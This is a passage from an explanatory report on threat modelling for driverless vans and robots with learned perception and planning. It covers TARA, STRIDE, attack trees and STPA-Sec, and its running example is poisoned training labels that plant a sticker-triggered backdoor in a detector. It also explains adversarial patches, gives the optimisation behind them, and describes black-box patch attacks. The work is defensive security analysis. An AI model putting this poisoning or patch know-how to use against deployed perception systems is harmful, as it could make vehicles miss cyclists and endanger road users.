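# Threat models for the cyber-security of autonomous vehicles and robots with learned perception and planning

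## What is a threat model, and what must it cover in a driverless vehicle or robot?

Threat modelling is a computer security practice in which the people responsible for a system work out how someone could attack it, and decide how to respond, before anyone tries. They produce a threat model, which is a structured record of the system's assets (anything whose compromise could cause harm), its possible attackers, the paths open to them, the resulting risks and the chosen responses. Microsoft employees did much of the early work from about 1999, as Shostack recounts in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). The car industry has its own version, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which the standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out.

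Threat modelling is harder for driverless vehicles and many robots because they contain learned components, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These components detect pedestrians in camera images and, increasingly, choose the vehicle's path.

### The four questions

Shostack, a consultant who led the design of one version of Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, refined four questions between 2006 and 2014 that he says organise most current work. The first, "What are we working on?", is answered with a picture of the system, often a diagram of where data flows. The second, "What can go wrong?", is answered with the ways someone could misuse or break the system. The third, "What are we going to do about it?", has four standard answers: reduce the risk, remove its cause, accept it, or transfer it to someone else. The fourth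 is "Did we do a good job?"

Shostack objects to the way many teams phrase the first question, "What are we building?", because it leads them to analyse the whole product, including finished parts, even though changes are easiest to make in the part under development. He is also wary of ever-larger views of a system, which tend to produce findings that nobody in the room can act on. This advice suits ordinary software better than driving software, where a team that looks only at its own object detector cannot tell which of the detector's mistakes would matter on the road.

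The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, softens the last question to "good enough" under *What is threat modeling?* and favors continuous refinement over a single delivery. Shostack's reservation is that "good enough" is hard to define. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, written for the web standards body's own specifications, adds a question about who may use the system or be affected by it. For a vehicle, those people include cyclists and pedestrians, who never agreed to take part.

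The example from here on is an invented driverless delivery van. It carries cameras, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and a satellite-positioning receiver. A learned object detector finds people, vehicles and signs in the sensor data, and a learned planner chooses the path. Every week the operator sends the vans an over-the-air update with new software and new model weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour. The vans send back recordings, which go into the next round of training.

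Real fleets of this kind are large. The Chinese manufacturer Neolix reports more than 30,000 autonomous delivery vehicles in over 320 cities (Browning, 2026, *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets*). Four months earlier, Neolix (2026) reported 21,000, with more than 2,000 in one city.

### Threat, vulnerability, attack and risk

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rules on vehicle cyber security, defines three of these words. A threat is a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. For the van, one threat is that somebody replaces the detector's weights with altered ones. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. For example, the van's computer might load any weights file it finds without checking where the file came from. The definition covers weaknesses in mitigations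 as well as in assets, so a safeguard can itself have a vulnerability.

The regulation defines risk as the potential that a threat will exploit a vulnerability and so cause harm. Definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, explicitly include two components, the likelihood of the event and the severity of its effects. The van's operator would have to estimate both the chance that someone swaps the file and what a van with an altered detector might do in a crowded street. The regulation uses the term "cyber-attack" without defining it. In ordinary usage, an attack is the deliberate act itself, such as a technician copying the altered file onto a van in the depot.

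Safety concerns unintended harm, while security concerns harm that someone is trying to cause. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, mentions a few deadly incidents involving pets and the driverless cars of the American operator Waymo. Those deaths are a safety matter because the account mentions no attacker. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested security by attacking a vehicle in a controlled trial. They blinded its depth camera and tampered with its perception software, and their detection methods caught both attacks.

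The two fields share much of their material. One definition in NIST's *vulnerability* entry covers weaknesses that a person may exploit on purpose or an event may trigger by accident, so a single list can serve both fields. They differ in how they treat probability. If two sensors fail independently, each in one hour out of a thousand, they fail together in one hour out of a million. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who has studied both sensors and chooses when to attack. Tsai and colleagues make the related point that extra sensors help against random problems but do little against someone who knows a particular sensor and targets it.

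### From sensing to control, and three ways to divide the work

Suppose a cyclist is ahead of the van. Sensing produces raw data such as images, a cloud of laser-measured points and a satellite position. Perception turns this data into a description, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead and slightly to the right. Prediction estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Planning selects a path and a speed that leave the cyclist room, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Then the van moves, the sensors record the changed scene, and the loop starts again.

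Each stage accepts most of its input from the previous stage without checking it. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri stress that perception outputs go straight into planning and control with little or no human oversight, so later stages can amplify an early error.

In a modular design, engineers build the stages as separate components and specify what passes between them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, criticise this design because its hand-made interfaces fail in rare situations and errors accumulate from one stage to the next. But the design is useful to a defender, because another program can inspect a list of detected objects, log it and compare it with a second sensor. The example van is modular, with such a list passing between its two learned parts.

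An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one learned model that turns sensor data into a planned path or control command. It may output a series of future positions $(x_i, y_i)$, or a steering angle and throttle and brake values. Hu and colleagues call these vision-action models, and Neolix uses a similar name for the model in its vans. They learn complicated driving directly from data, but Hu and colleagues describe them as largely black boxes. An end-to-end model has fewer internal boundaries to mark in a threat model and fewer places to add a check.

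A vision-language-action model takes images and instructions in words and produces actions. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

$$a_t = H(F(x))$$

where $x$ holds the images, the text and the vehicle's own state, $F$ is a large model trained on pictures and language, and $H$ is a smaller part that turns the result into an action $a_t$. NVIDIA offers an example in Alpamayo 2 Super, which joins a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to a 2-billion-parameter action model, takes video from up to seven cameras, and returns a path together with a written explanation. Some designs keep the language model in an advisory role and leave the driving to a conventional planner. Among general-purpose robots the unified kind is becoming dominant, according to Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*.

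Researchers disagree about whether language makes these systems easier to oversee. Hu and colleagues expect it to, and *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) likewise criticizes vision-action models because, without language, engineers have no principled way to inspect their reasoning. Li and colleagues point out that the language component also brings in the known weaknesses of chatbots. A written explanation is useful for review, but it offers protection only if it matches what produced the action.

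Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned components that train together but also output explicit objects and road layouts, which other software can verify. A separate layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo presents this design as an argument against pure end-to-end driving, and repeats the argument against its competitors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in the comparison, but explicit intermediate outputs do give other software something to check. Waymo also calls the checking layer AI-based, so the threat model must treat that layer as another learned component to protect.

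### The life cycle

A driving model changes throughout its working life, so the threat model should cover the places where it changes as well as the vehicle. The cycle starts with collecting data and labelling it, for instance by marking which pixels show a pedestrian. The next stages are training the model, releasing it to the vehicles and operating it. Recordings from operation are then used in the next cycle.

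Waymo has automated most of the work of improving its driving model. An automated critic searches the driving logs for poor behaviour, and other models label the relevant data. Engineers then retrain the driving model, which is tested in closed-loop simulation, where the simulated traffic reacts to what the model does. A safety review precedes release. NVIDIA promotes Alpamayo 2 Super as a labeller that could cut annotation time from months to days, and as a teacher for the smaller models that run inside cars. If the labeller has a flaw, every model that learns from its labels may inherit it.

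Robot developers get their training data from even more scattered sources. Li and colleagues cite the Open X-Embodiment collection, which combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions on 22 kinds of robot. A company that trains on this data relies on the care of laboratories it may never have dealt with. At the other end of the life cycle, UNECE requires manufacturers to manage cyber security until the last vehicle of a type has left the road, years after the engineers who trained its first model have moved on.

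### Why learned components need separate treatment

A reviewer can read the code that decides when a conventional program brakes, but a neural network's weights are millions or billions of numbers, none of which stands for a rule about braking. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), written for two European Union bodies, describes the rules as implicit, drawn from the statistics of large data collections. Security staff therefore have no written rules to search for flaws and must rely mainly on tests, which cover only some of the situations the vehicle will meet.

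An attacker can also cause errors from outside the vehicle with adversarial inputs, which are objects, signals or images designed to make a learned component err. These attacks may require no access to the vehicle's computers, and encryption and passwords do not prevent them. Dede and colleagues give paint on the road and stickers on a stop sign as examples. They added in 2021 that knowledge of the danger came from theory and controlled experiments. A threat model should therefore rate the danger carefully, but still include it.

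Training data, finally, does the job that code does elsewhere. Most vision-language-action models learn by imitation, and Li and colleagues give the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,l)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, each a recorded run $\tau$ with an instruction $l$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the demonstrator's action $a_t$, given the observations $o$ up to that moment. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the demonstrated actions become probable. At this stage the desired behaviour is specified only in $D$, so someone who alters enough of $D$ changes the behaviour without editing the program's code, an attack called data poisoning.

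Standard protections address only some of the threats. Tsai and colleagues' test vehicle periodically computes a cryptographic fingerprint of its software and weights, which exposes a swapped file. The check would still pass if the model had learned from poisoned data, because the file on the vehicle would be exactly the one the operator released. It would also pass while a sticker was fooling the detector.

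### Describing the attacker

A usable description of an attacker gives their goal, knowledge, access and resources, because "a hacker" is too vague to plan against. For example, a parcel thief wants a driverless van to stop in a quiet street, has watched several vans go by, can reach only objects beside the road, and has little money. Defences against this thief do nothing about a resentful employee of a labelling contractor, who may want to embarrass the operator, never goes near a van, and can change training labels all day as part of the job.

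The standard assumptions about an attacker's knowledge range from white-box, where the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights, to black-box, where the attacker lacks that knowledge and can at most supply inputs and observe the results. Keeping a model secret is a weaker defence than it may appear. NVIDIA publishes Alpamayo 2 Super's weights and allows companies to deploy models derived from it, so an attacker could study the model on which a commercial system is based. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that attacks often carry over from one model to another.

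Many attackers have only partial access to the system they target. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) criticises an earlier attack on robots for assuming access to complete runs of the robot's task, which few real attackers would have. The attacker in the 2026 paper observes only the start of a run and can still disrupt the robot. A threat model should record such assumptions beside each finding, because a result that depends on full access may overstate the danger, and limited access does not prove that the robot is safe.

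### The van's assets and trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of the system or the world into a more trusted one. Tsai and colleagues tabulate the attack surface (the points where an attacker can first act), the impact and possible mitigations for each of seven layers of a vehicle. The table below adapts that approach to the van and also covers training. Its middle column lists damage scenarios, the harm that follows if someone compromises the asset.

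| Asset | Damage scenario | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar and position data | The van misses an obstacle or mistakes its own location | From the street and sky into the sensors |
| Detector output | The planner steers around nothing, or into something | From the detector into the planner |
| Steering and braking commands | The van departs from its planned path | From the planner, over the onboard network, into the control units |
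| Update channel and model weights | Every van in the fleet misbehaves within a week | From the operator's servers, by radio link, into the van |
| Training data and labels | The next model learns a dangerous habit | From the vans and outside labellers into the training store |
| Stored road recordings | Strangers obtain images of people and their homes | From outside networks into the operator's servers |

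The operator can require proof of origin from an update server but not from a stop sign, so the first boundary in the table stays open as long as the van drives on public roads. An attack at one boundary can also reach others. If the cameras record an altered sign, the image can enter the training store with that day's data and get a wrong label there. A later update can then carry the resulting error to vans that never passed the sign.

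## How is a threat model built, step by step?

A list of assets and trust boundaries shows the van's operator what could be attacked, but not which attacks deserve money and attention. The car industry decides this with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a group of modular methods set out in ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The standard covers what to do but not how, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) remark in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*. Analysts therefore carry out its steps with tools from elsewhere in computer security, and most of these tools suit conventional software better than learned components.

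### One threat through the seven activities

Before starting the TARA, the operator defines the item, which is the standard's term for one or more components that perform a function at the vehicle level. In the van example, that function is detecting people, vehicles and signs. The item definition records the item's boundary, functions, preliminary architecture and any security assumptions.

An analyst can easily miss a threat at this step. A training server in an office performs no function on the vehicle, so an analyst who reads the definition strictly will draw the boundary around the van and treat the detector's weights as a finished part. The operator should at least write down the assumption that nobody has falsified the training labels, because the threat in this example is that an attacker does so.

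The analyst first identifies the assets and pairs each with a property worth protecting, normally confidentiality, integrity or availability, then works out what harm would follow from losing that property. In this case, the asset is the set of labels that mark where cyclists appear in the training images. The property is integrity, meaning that nobody changes the labels without authority, and the damage scenario is a van hitting a cyclist it failed to detect. Under the standard, a damage scenario must affect a road user, so "the detector becomes less accurate" does not qualify until the analyst has worked out what the van would then do.

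The threat scenario describes the cause. For example, the resentful employee of the labelling contractor might change labels so that the next detector misses cyclists whenever a particular sticker is in view. Hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present is called a backdoor.

Analysts rate impact by harm alone, scoring the damage scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. A collision with a cyclist is severe for safety, and the operator might call it major for finance and negligible for privacy. In the standard's worked example, which Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, an attacker switches off a headlamp at night, and this also rates as severe. A driver can still brake when the headlamps go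 out, but Benyahya, Collen and colleagues object in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that existing TARA methods neglect the absence of human control, as well as the problems of decisions learned from data.

The attack path is the sequence of steps that brings the threat scenario about. Analysts can work down from the scenario or up from known vulnerabilities. In the van's case:

1. The employee changes the labels.
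2. The training store accepts the batch.
3. Training builds the backdoor into the weights.
4. The release tests, which contain no sticker, find nothing wrong.
5. The weekly update carries the weights to the fleet.
6. Someone puts up the sticker at a junction.

The attacker carries out only the first and last steps. The operator's own staff and servers do the rest.

Next the analyst rates the feasibility of each path from very low to high, using factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it requires. Where several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the analyst uses the rating of the easiest one. Suppose that rating is medium.

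The risk value combines impact and feasibility on a scale from 1 to 5. Organisations may use their own formula or matrix. In the matrix that Marques and colleagues take from the headlamp example, a severe impact and medium feasibility give a risk value of 4 for both the headlamp and the van. The van's major financial impact gives 3, and its negligible privacy impact gives 1. The operator can keep these values separate so that a harmless result in one category does not lower the risk value of a lethal one in another.

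The last step is to decide how to treat the risk. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues, 2022) lists Shostack's four answers under slightly different names. The operator could avoid the risk by ending outside labelling, reduce it by having a second person check the labels, share it through insurance or a contract, or retain it. A decision to reduce the risk leads to a cybersecurity goal, such as "no single person can change a label unnoticed", which engineers turn into requirements. A decision to share or retain it leads to a cybersecurity claim, a written statement about the risk that can include the reasons for accepting it.

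### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

Threat scenarios have to come from somewhere, and the usual starting point is a data-flow diagram. It shows the parts that handle data, the stores that hold it and the flows between them. In the version that Ebrahimi and colleagues use, analysts also mark the assets that each part or connection carries. A small one for the van could look like this, with double arrows where data crosses a trust boundary:

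```
labelling contractor ==> training store --> training run --> update server ==> weights on the van

street ==> cameras --> detector (uses the weights) --> planner --> steering and brakes
```

A diagram of the running vehicle would contain only the lower line, so it could not show the poisoned labels. Because even the full diagram represents the detector as a box, it shows that labels influence the van's behaviour but not how many would have to be altered to change that behaviour.

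STRIDE, a set of six threat categories that originated at Microsoft, gives the analyst questions to ask about each part and flow. Attacks in each category violate a corresponding security property.

| Category | Property violated | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A false satellite signal passes for a real one |
| Tampering | Integrity | The contractor's employee changes labels |
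| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The employee denies it, and no log proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone copies the detector's weights |
| Denial of service | Availability | False obstacles keep the van from moving |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A diagnostic program gains the power to send steering commands |

STRIDE works well as a memory aid. Few engineers would think of repudiation unprompted, but after a poisoning incident the operator will want to know who changed which label. But as Marques and colleagues point out, the categories don't describe how an attack works, so the analyst has to get that knowledge elsewhere.

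Learned perception also blurs the categories. *Autonomous Driving Security*, by Hoque and Hasan, applies STRIDE to a modular self-driving system and lists false lidar returns under three categories: spoofing because they imitate real reflections, tampering when the attacker shapes them to fool a neural network, and denial of service when a phantom obstacle keeps the car stopped at a green light. All three classifications are valid, so a count of threats per category means little. A category can also suggest the wrong defence. The standard defence against spoofing is authentication, but neither a reflected laser pulse nor a stop sign can provide it.

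Hoque and Hasan also classify adversarial inputs as tampering, along with trojaned models, which an attacker has retrained to contain a backdoor. An adversarial input, however, does not change the model.

### Attack trees

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into the conditions that would achieve it. Under an AND node the attacker needs every branch, and under an OR node any one of them will do. Here is a tree for the poisoned labels, with an assumed feasibility beside each leaf:

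```
GOAL: a van fails to detect a cyclist when the sticker is in view
 AND
 |-- A. The released detector contains the backdoor
 |     OR
 |     |-- A1. A contractor's employee changes labels          [medium]
 |     |-- A2. An outsider changes labels with a stolen login  [low]
 |
 |-- B. Someone places the sticker where the cameras see it    [high]
```

Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe the rules for combining the ratings in EVITA, a European research project on vehicle networks. If the branches have feasibilities $P_i$, then

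$$A_{\text{OR}} = \max_i P_i, \qquad A_{\text{AND}} = \min_i P_i$$

An attacker with a choice takes the easiest route, so condition A is rated medium. An attacker who needs both A and B is limited by the harder one, so the goal is rated medium too. The AND rule is crude, because it gives a chain of ten awkward steps the same feasibility rating as its hardest step.

The tree is most useful for deciding where to place defences. Stronger passwords at the contractor would hinder only the outsider in A2, while checking labels again as they arrive would hinder both A1 and A2. Ebrahimi and colleagues recommend attack paths for this reason. They argue that earlier car-industry methods list isolated threats, ignoring how the design connects them, and so give no sound basis for judging feasibility. This criticism is fair, although they were promoting their own method and a tool called ThreatGet.

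With a learned component, some branches of the attack tree describe uncertain outcomes rather than actions. An attacker either has the stolen login or does not, but whether the altered labels produce a backdoor depends on the rest of the data and on the training run. Anyone building the tree has to assume a result that only an experiment could establish.

### STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec, the security version of systems-theoretic process analysis, starts with unacceptable losses and works back to their causes, whereas the tools described so far start with parts of the system. The analyst lists hazards that could lead to each loss, models which functions control which others, and asks how each function could become dangerous. A function might give wrong information, or it might give information at the wrong time, to the wrong recipient or not at all.

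*Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Ghosh, 2024), a Ford-sponsored dissertation, applied a TARA and STPA-Sec to the same camera-based object classifier. The TARA started from seven assets, including the camera, the raw image and the classifier's code, and produced 23 threat scenarios. The STPA-Sec analysis started from losses, such as death or injury, and hazards, such as a vehicle not stopping for an object in its path. That led Ghosh to include objects in the road in the system. The resulting list of causes included tape or paint on an object, an image projected onto it and a picture made to fool the classifier.

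The standard covers the vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, so an asset list can easily omit outside objects such as a truck in the next lane. STPA-Sec, on the other hand, has no built-in way to rate its findings. Ghosh therefore proposed using STPA-Sec to find the causes, STRIDE to sort them, and TARA-style ratings, plus an extra factor for the algorithm's robustness, to rank them.

Training data gets little attention even here. It is not among Ghosh's seven assets, and poisoning reappears only as one of several attacks that the robustness factor should account for. An analyst using STPA-Sec could trace the problem to the labelling contractor by asking why the classifier gave wrong information, but only if they had included training in the control model.

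### Catalogues of attacks on AI

Two public catalogues can help an analyst who knows cars but is unfamiliar with many of the ways to attack a neural network. MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, arranges attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker wants) and technique (how they get it), and links them to documented cases. NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy and glossary whose 2025 edition draws on more than 400 references. It divides attacks first by whether the AI system makes predictions or generates content, and then by the attacker's objective.

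For the van, checking labels would miss some of the attacks in the catalogues. NIST has separate entries for clean-label poisoning and clean-label backdoors, in which the attacker tampers with the images but leaves the labels correct, so a second labeller would approve every label.

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide by staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, compared the two catalogues with its own list of eleven attack types. It found overlaps that could confuse a practitioner. For instance, NIST gives model poisoning three identifiers, depending on the type of system and the attacker's objective. It also found that neither catalogue had an entry for adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a harmful purpose, and that ATLAS had none for some ways of inferring facts about the training data.

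Both catalogues cover AI in general, which is a larger limitation for vehicles. ATLAS has an entry for evading a model, but the operator has to work out separately what the van does after its detector misses a cyclist.

### Recording where an attack starts

Researchers most often call attacks on learned components "backdoors" or "patches", but neither word is precise enough for a threat model. An attacker can plant a backdoor through training data, a downloaded model or a third-party component, and its trigger can be a phrase, an object or a particular state of the robot. A patch is a printed pattern, usually meant to fool perception, but one attack on robots uses it to disrupt the model's written reasoning.

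Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences published in August, propose four separate fields:

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$$

$B_0$ is the first trust boundary that the attacker breaches, $M$ is the mechanism, $P$ is the path of later boundaries the influence spreads through, and $E$ is the final effect. Two attacks on the van both involve a sticker at a junction and end in the same collision.

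| Field | Poisoned labels | Adversarial sticker |
|---|---|---|
| First boundary | From the labelling contractor into the training store | From the street into the cameras |
| Mechanism | Data poisoning that plants a backdoor | Adversarial input |
| Path | Weights, update channel, detector when it sees the sticker, planner | Detector, planner |
| Effect | The van hits a cyclist it did not detect | The van hits a cyclist it did not detect |

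An entry that reads "sticker attack, van misses cyclist" would fit either column, and an engineer who read it would probably try to make the detector more robust to stickers. That would not keep the contractor's employee out of the training store, and the next attack could use a different trigger, such as a hat. Liu and colleagues offer an ordered list of questions for settling such cases. The first is whether the attacker wrote anything into the model's training or distribution. If so, that is the entry point, however the trigger later arrives.

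The scheme also separates two attacks that look alike to a bystander. An attacker who distorts what the camera records has breached the sensor boundary. If the attacker instead puts up a convincing but false "road closed" sign, the camera and the detector both work correctly, and the mistake is to treat the sign as authoritative. Better perception would only make the van read the false sign more reliably, so the defence has to limit what an unverified sign can make the van do.

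The notation is harder to apply to an end-to-end model, which has few internal boundaries to record in the path. Liu and colleagues concede that assigning an entry point in such a model involves judgement. To write down $B_0$, the analyst must still name a place where somebody could install a defence.

### Joining hazard analysis with threat analysis

Car makers already assess accidental failures with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from the functional safety standard ISO 26262. HARA rates each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the relevant driving situation arises and how well a driver could control it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) proposes running HARA alongside threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), with both starting from the same item definition. HARA then produces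 safety goals, and TARA produces decisions about risk treatment.

The reason for joining them is that the same weakness can matter to both, as when an unfamiliar object confuses the network by chance or because somebody put it there. Pavlitska and colleagues organise their April 2026 analysis of a camera-based perception network around five such weaknesses, which they call limitations:

- Generalisation: the network performs poorly on data unlike its training data.
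- Efficiency: it needs so much computation that its answers can arrive late.
- Explainability: nobody can readily trace why it gave an answer.
- Plausibility: it can be confident about impossible things, such as a pedestrian floating in the air.
- Robustness: small changes to its input can cause errors, especially changes that an attacker has designed.

They name six assets and analyse three of them: the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the network and its outputs. They set aside the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the model update and training pipeline, on the ground that the five limitations do not directly affect them. The TARA half then yields these ratings:

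| Limitation | Threat scenario | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | An unfamiliar object makes the network fail | Medium | High |
| Generalisation | A shift in the data causes missed detections | Medium | High |
| Efficiency | Fast-changing scenes slow perception down | Medium | Medium |
| Efficiency | Late outputs disturb planning | Low | Low |
| Explainability | A misclassification stays hidden because nobody can trace it | Medium | Medium |
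| Plausibility | An object that makes no sense in the scene causes a wrong decision | Low | Medium |
| Robustness | A crafted object adds noise to the sensor data | Medium | High |
| Robustness | Manipulated images poison the training data | High | High |
| Robustness | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium | High |

Poisoning is the only scenario that Pavlitska and colleagues rate as having high feasibility, because of "easy injection". It enters through the training pipeline, an asset they set aside, but they list it under the behaviour of the network, where its effect appears. The notation of Liu and colleagues would make the omission obvious, because the first boundary would be the training pipeline. The treatment Pavlitska and colleagues choose, monitoring the integrity of the dataset, also applies to the training pipeline.

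How easy poisoning is depends on who can write to the training store. The contractor's employee can write to it directly, unlike a passer-by, so a single rating for "an attacker" hides the most important difference. Pavlitska and colleagues state that the ratings are their own judgement, made without incident data or an expert panel. The workflow is more valuable than the ratings because it requires safety and security staff to examine the same network at the same time.

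### What the diagram leaves out

All of these methods work from a description of the system, and the description can be wrong. Ma, a senior cybersecurity engineer at the self-driving truck developer PlusAI, makes this objection in a July 2026 company post, *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving*. In the post's hypothetical example, any program on a vehicle computer can connect to a shared message channel without authentication. An attacker who gains control of even a minor program can therefore send false messages to perception, planning and control. The TARA omits this entry point because the channel is two levels of detail below the diagrams the analysts used.

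On the van's diagram, the channel would be part of the arrow from the detector to the planner. The arrow correctly shows that the planner receives its list of objects from the detector, but it doesn't show that a logging program could also send the planner a list.

Ma blames the way companies organise the work as much as the method. Security staff often receive design documents but never see the code, so a review can confirm only that the threat model covers everything in the documents. Ma recommends that engineers map the interfaces that are actually exposed, probe the system by hand before they finalise the threat model, and then write up the findings in the documents the standard requires. Safety mechanisms need the same scrutiny. If a watchdog program stops the vehicle whenever it detects a certain fault, an attacker who can imitate the fault can stop the vehicle at any time.

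The messaging example is hypothetical, and Ma offers no data for the prediction that looking at the code will overturn half of a team's initial assumptions. PlusAI sells automated driving, so the post also advertises the company's thoroughness. But missing authentication between internal programs is a common flaw, and the argument doesn't depend on PlusAI's products.

Besides the TARA, ISO/SAE call for engineers to verify the finished design and validate it on the vehicle. They also define penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attacks to look for ways to defeat the cybersecurity goals. Those goals come from the threat scenarios in the TARA, so if nobody wrote down the open channel, testers who keep to the goals may never try it.

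There are still good reasons to start with diagrams. Ebrahimi and colleagues recommend analysis at the earliest stage of design, when the details are incomplete and there may be no code to read. That is also when it is easiest to require internal messages to carry proof of origin, and an analyst who asks the STRIDE question about spoofing at the arrow into the planner has a fair chance of raising the matter. By Ebrahimi and colleagues' figures, a vehicle can contain 140 to 200 electronic control units, so code reviewers need some guide to where to begin. Code review could find the open channel but not a backdoor in the detector's weights, for which the only clue may be the line in the diagram from the labelling contractor to the training store.

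For the van, it makes sense to draw the diagram early and correct it as soon as there is a working vehicle. Engineers would list every open network port, message channel and area of shared memory on the van's computer and compare the list with the diagram's arrows. The analyst would add an arrow for each missing item and repeat the attack path analysis from there.

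## How can an attacker deceive sensors and perception models?

On the delivery van's diagram, the arrow from the street into the cameras crosses a trust boundary, and the operator cannot close that path. An attacker can exploit it by altering the scene, for instance with a printed pattern that a working sensor records accurately, or by altering the signal that reaches the sensor, for instance by shining a laser into the lidar. In either case, the attacker aims to make the van miss a real object, detect one that isn't there, or mislabel one.

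### Why small changes can fool a trained network

According to Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, researchers first showed in 2013 that image changes too slight for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer. By 2018, others had caused such errors by putting stickers on real traffic signs.

Arithmetic explains much of the effect. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by a small amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that lowers the score, the total change is

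$$\Delta s = -\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A 416 × 416 colour image contains 519,168 values. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the score falls by about 5.2. Random noise of the same strength would typically change the score by less than 0.01, because its upward and downward effects cancel out. A real network behaves roughly like a single weighted sum when the changes to its input are small.

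Training does not remove the weakness, because it rewards correct answers on images like those in the training set, whatever features the network uses. Researchers still disagree about what those features are. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an older view that image networks rely mainly on texture with newer experiments that point to local shape.

### The optimisation problem behind a patch

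Someone in the street cannot adjust every pixel. They control the surface of an object, and the camera sees that surface from changing distances and angles and in changing light. An adversarial patch makes up for this by altering a small area as strongly as the attacker likes. The attacker looks for one pattern that works on average over the expected conditions. In a form close to that of Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the problem is

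$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\; t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(A(x,\delta,t)),\,y\big)\Big] + \lambda\, L_{tv}(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern and $\delta^*$ is the best one found. The image $x$ comes from a collection $X$, and $t$ is one combination of viewing angle, distance and light from the range $T$. The function $A$ places the pattern in the image under those conditions, $f$ is the detector, and $y$ is the correct description of the scene. The loss $L$ falls as the detector errs in the way the attacker wants. When the goal is to hide an object, $L$ is usually the detector's confidence that the object is present. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and conditions. $L_{tv}$ measures the differences between neighbouring pixels in the pattern, so minimising it keeps the pattern smooth, and $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness counts.

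The formula assumes that the attacker has $f$ or a good substitute for it, and that $T$ matches the real street. A threat model should record both assumptions. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of patch at several distances, angles and light levels. They scored the detector by average precision, which falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. Average precision was about 60% close to the patches and 85% at nine metres, so the patches worked best at short range, where a vehicle has the least time to react. Brighter light also weakened the attack.

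### Altering the scene

An attacker needs a printer, a suitable surface and some knowledge of the detector to make a printed patch or camouflage garment. Most published patches hide a person or vehicle, while others create false objects or make a detector misread a sign.

An attacker may need little knowledge of the detector. *PatchBandit*, the attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), uses only the confidence scores that a detector returns, within a fixed number of queries. It suppressed detections strongly in convolutional networks, which analyse an image starting from small neighbourhoods, and substantially in a transformer, which relates all parts of the image to each other. An attacker can get confidence scores by buying or stealing the same detector that the van uses, but not by watching the van from the pavement.

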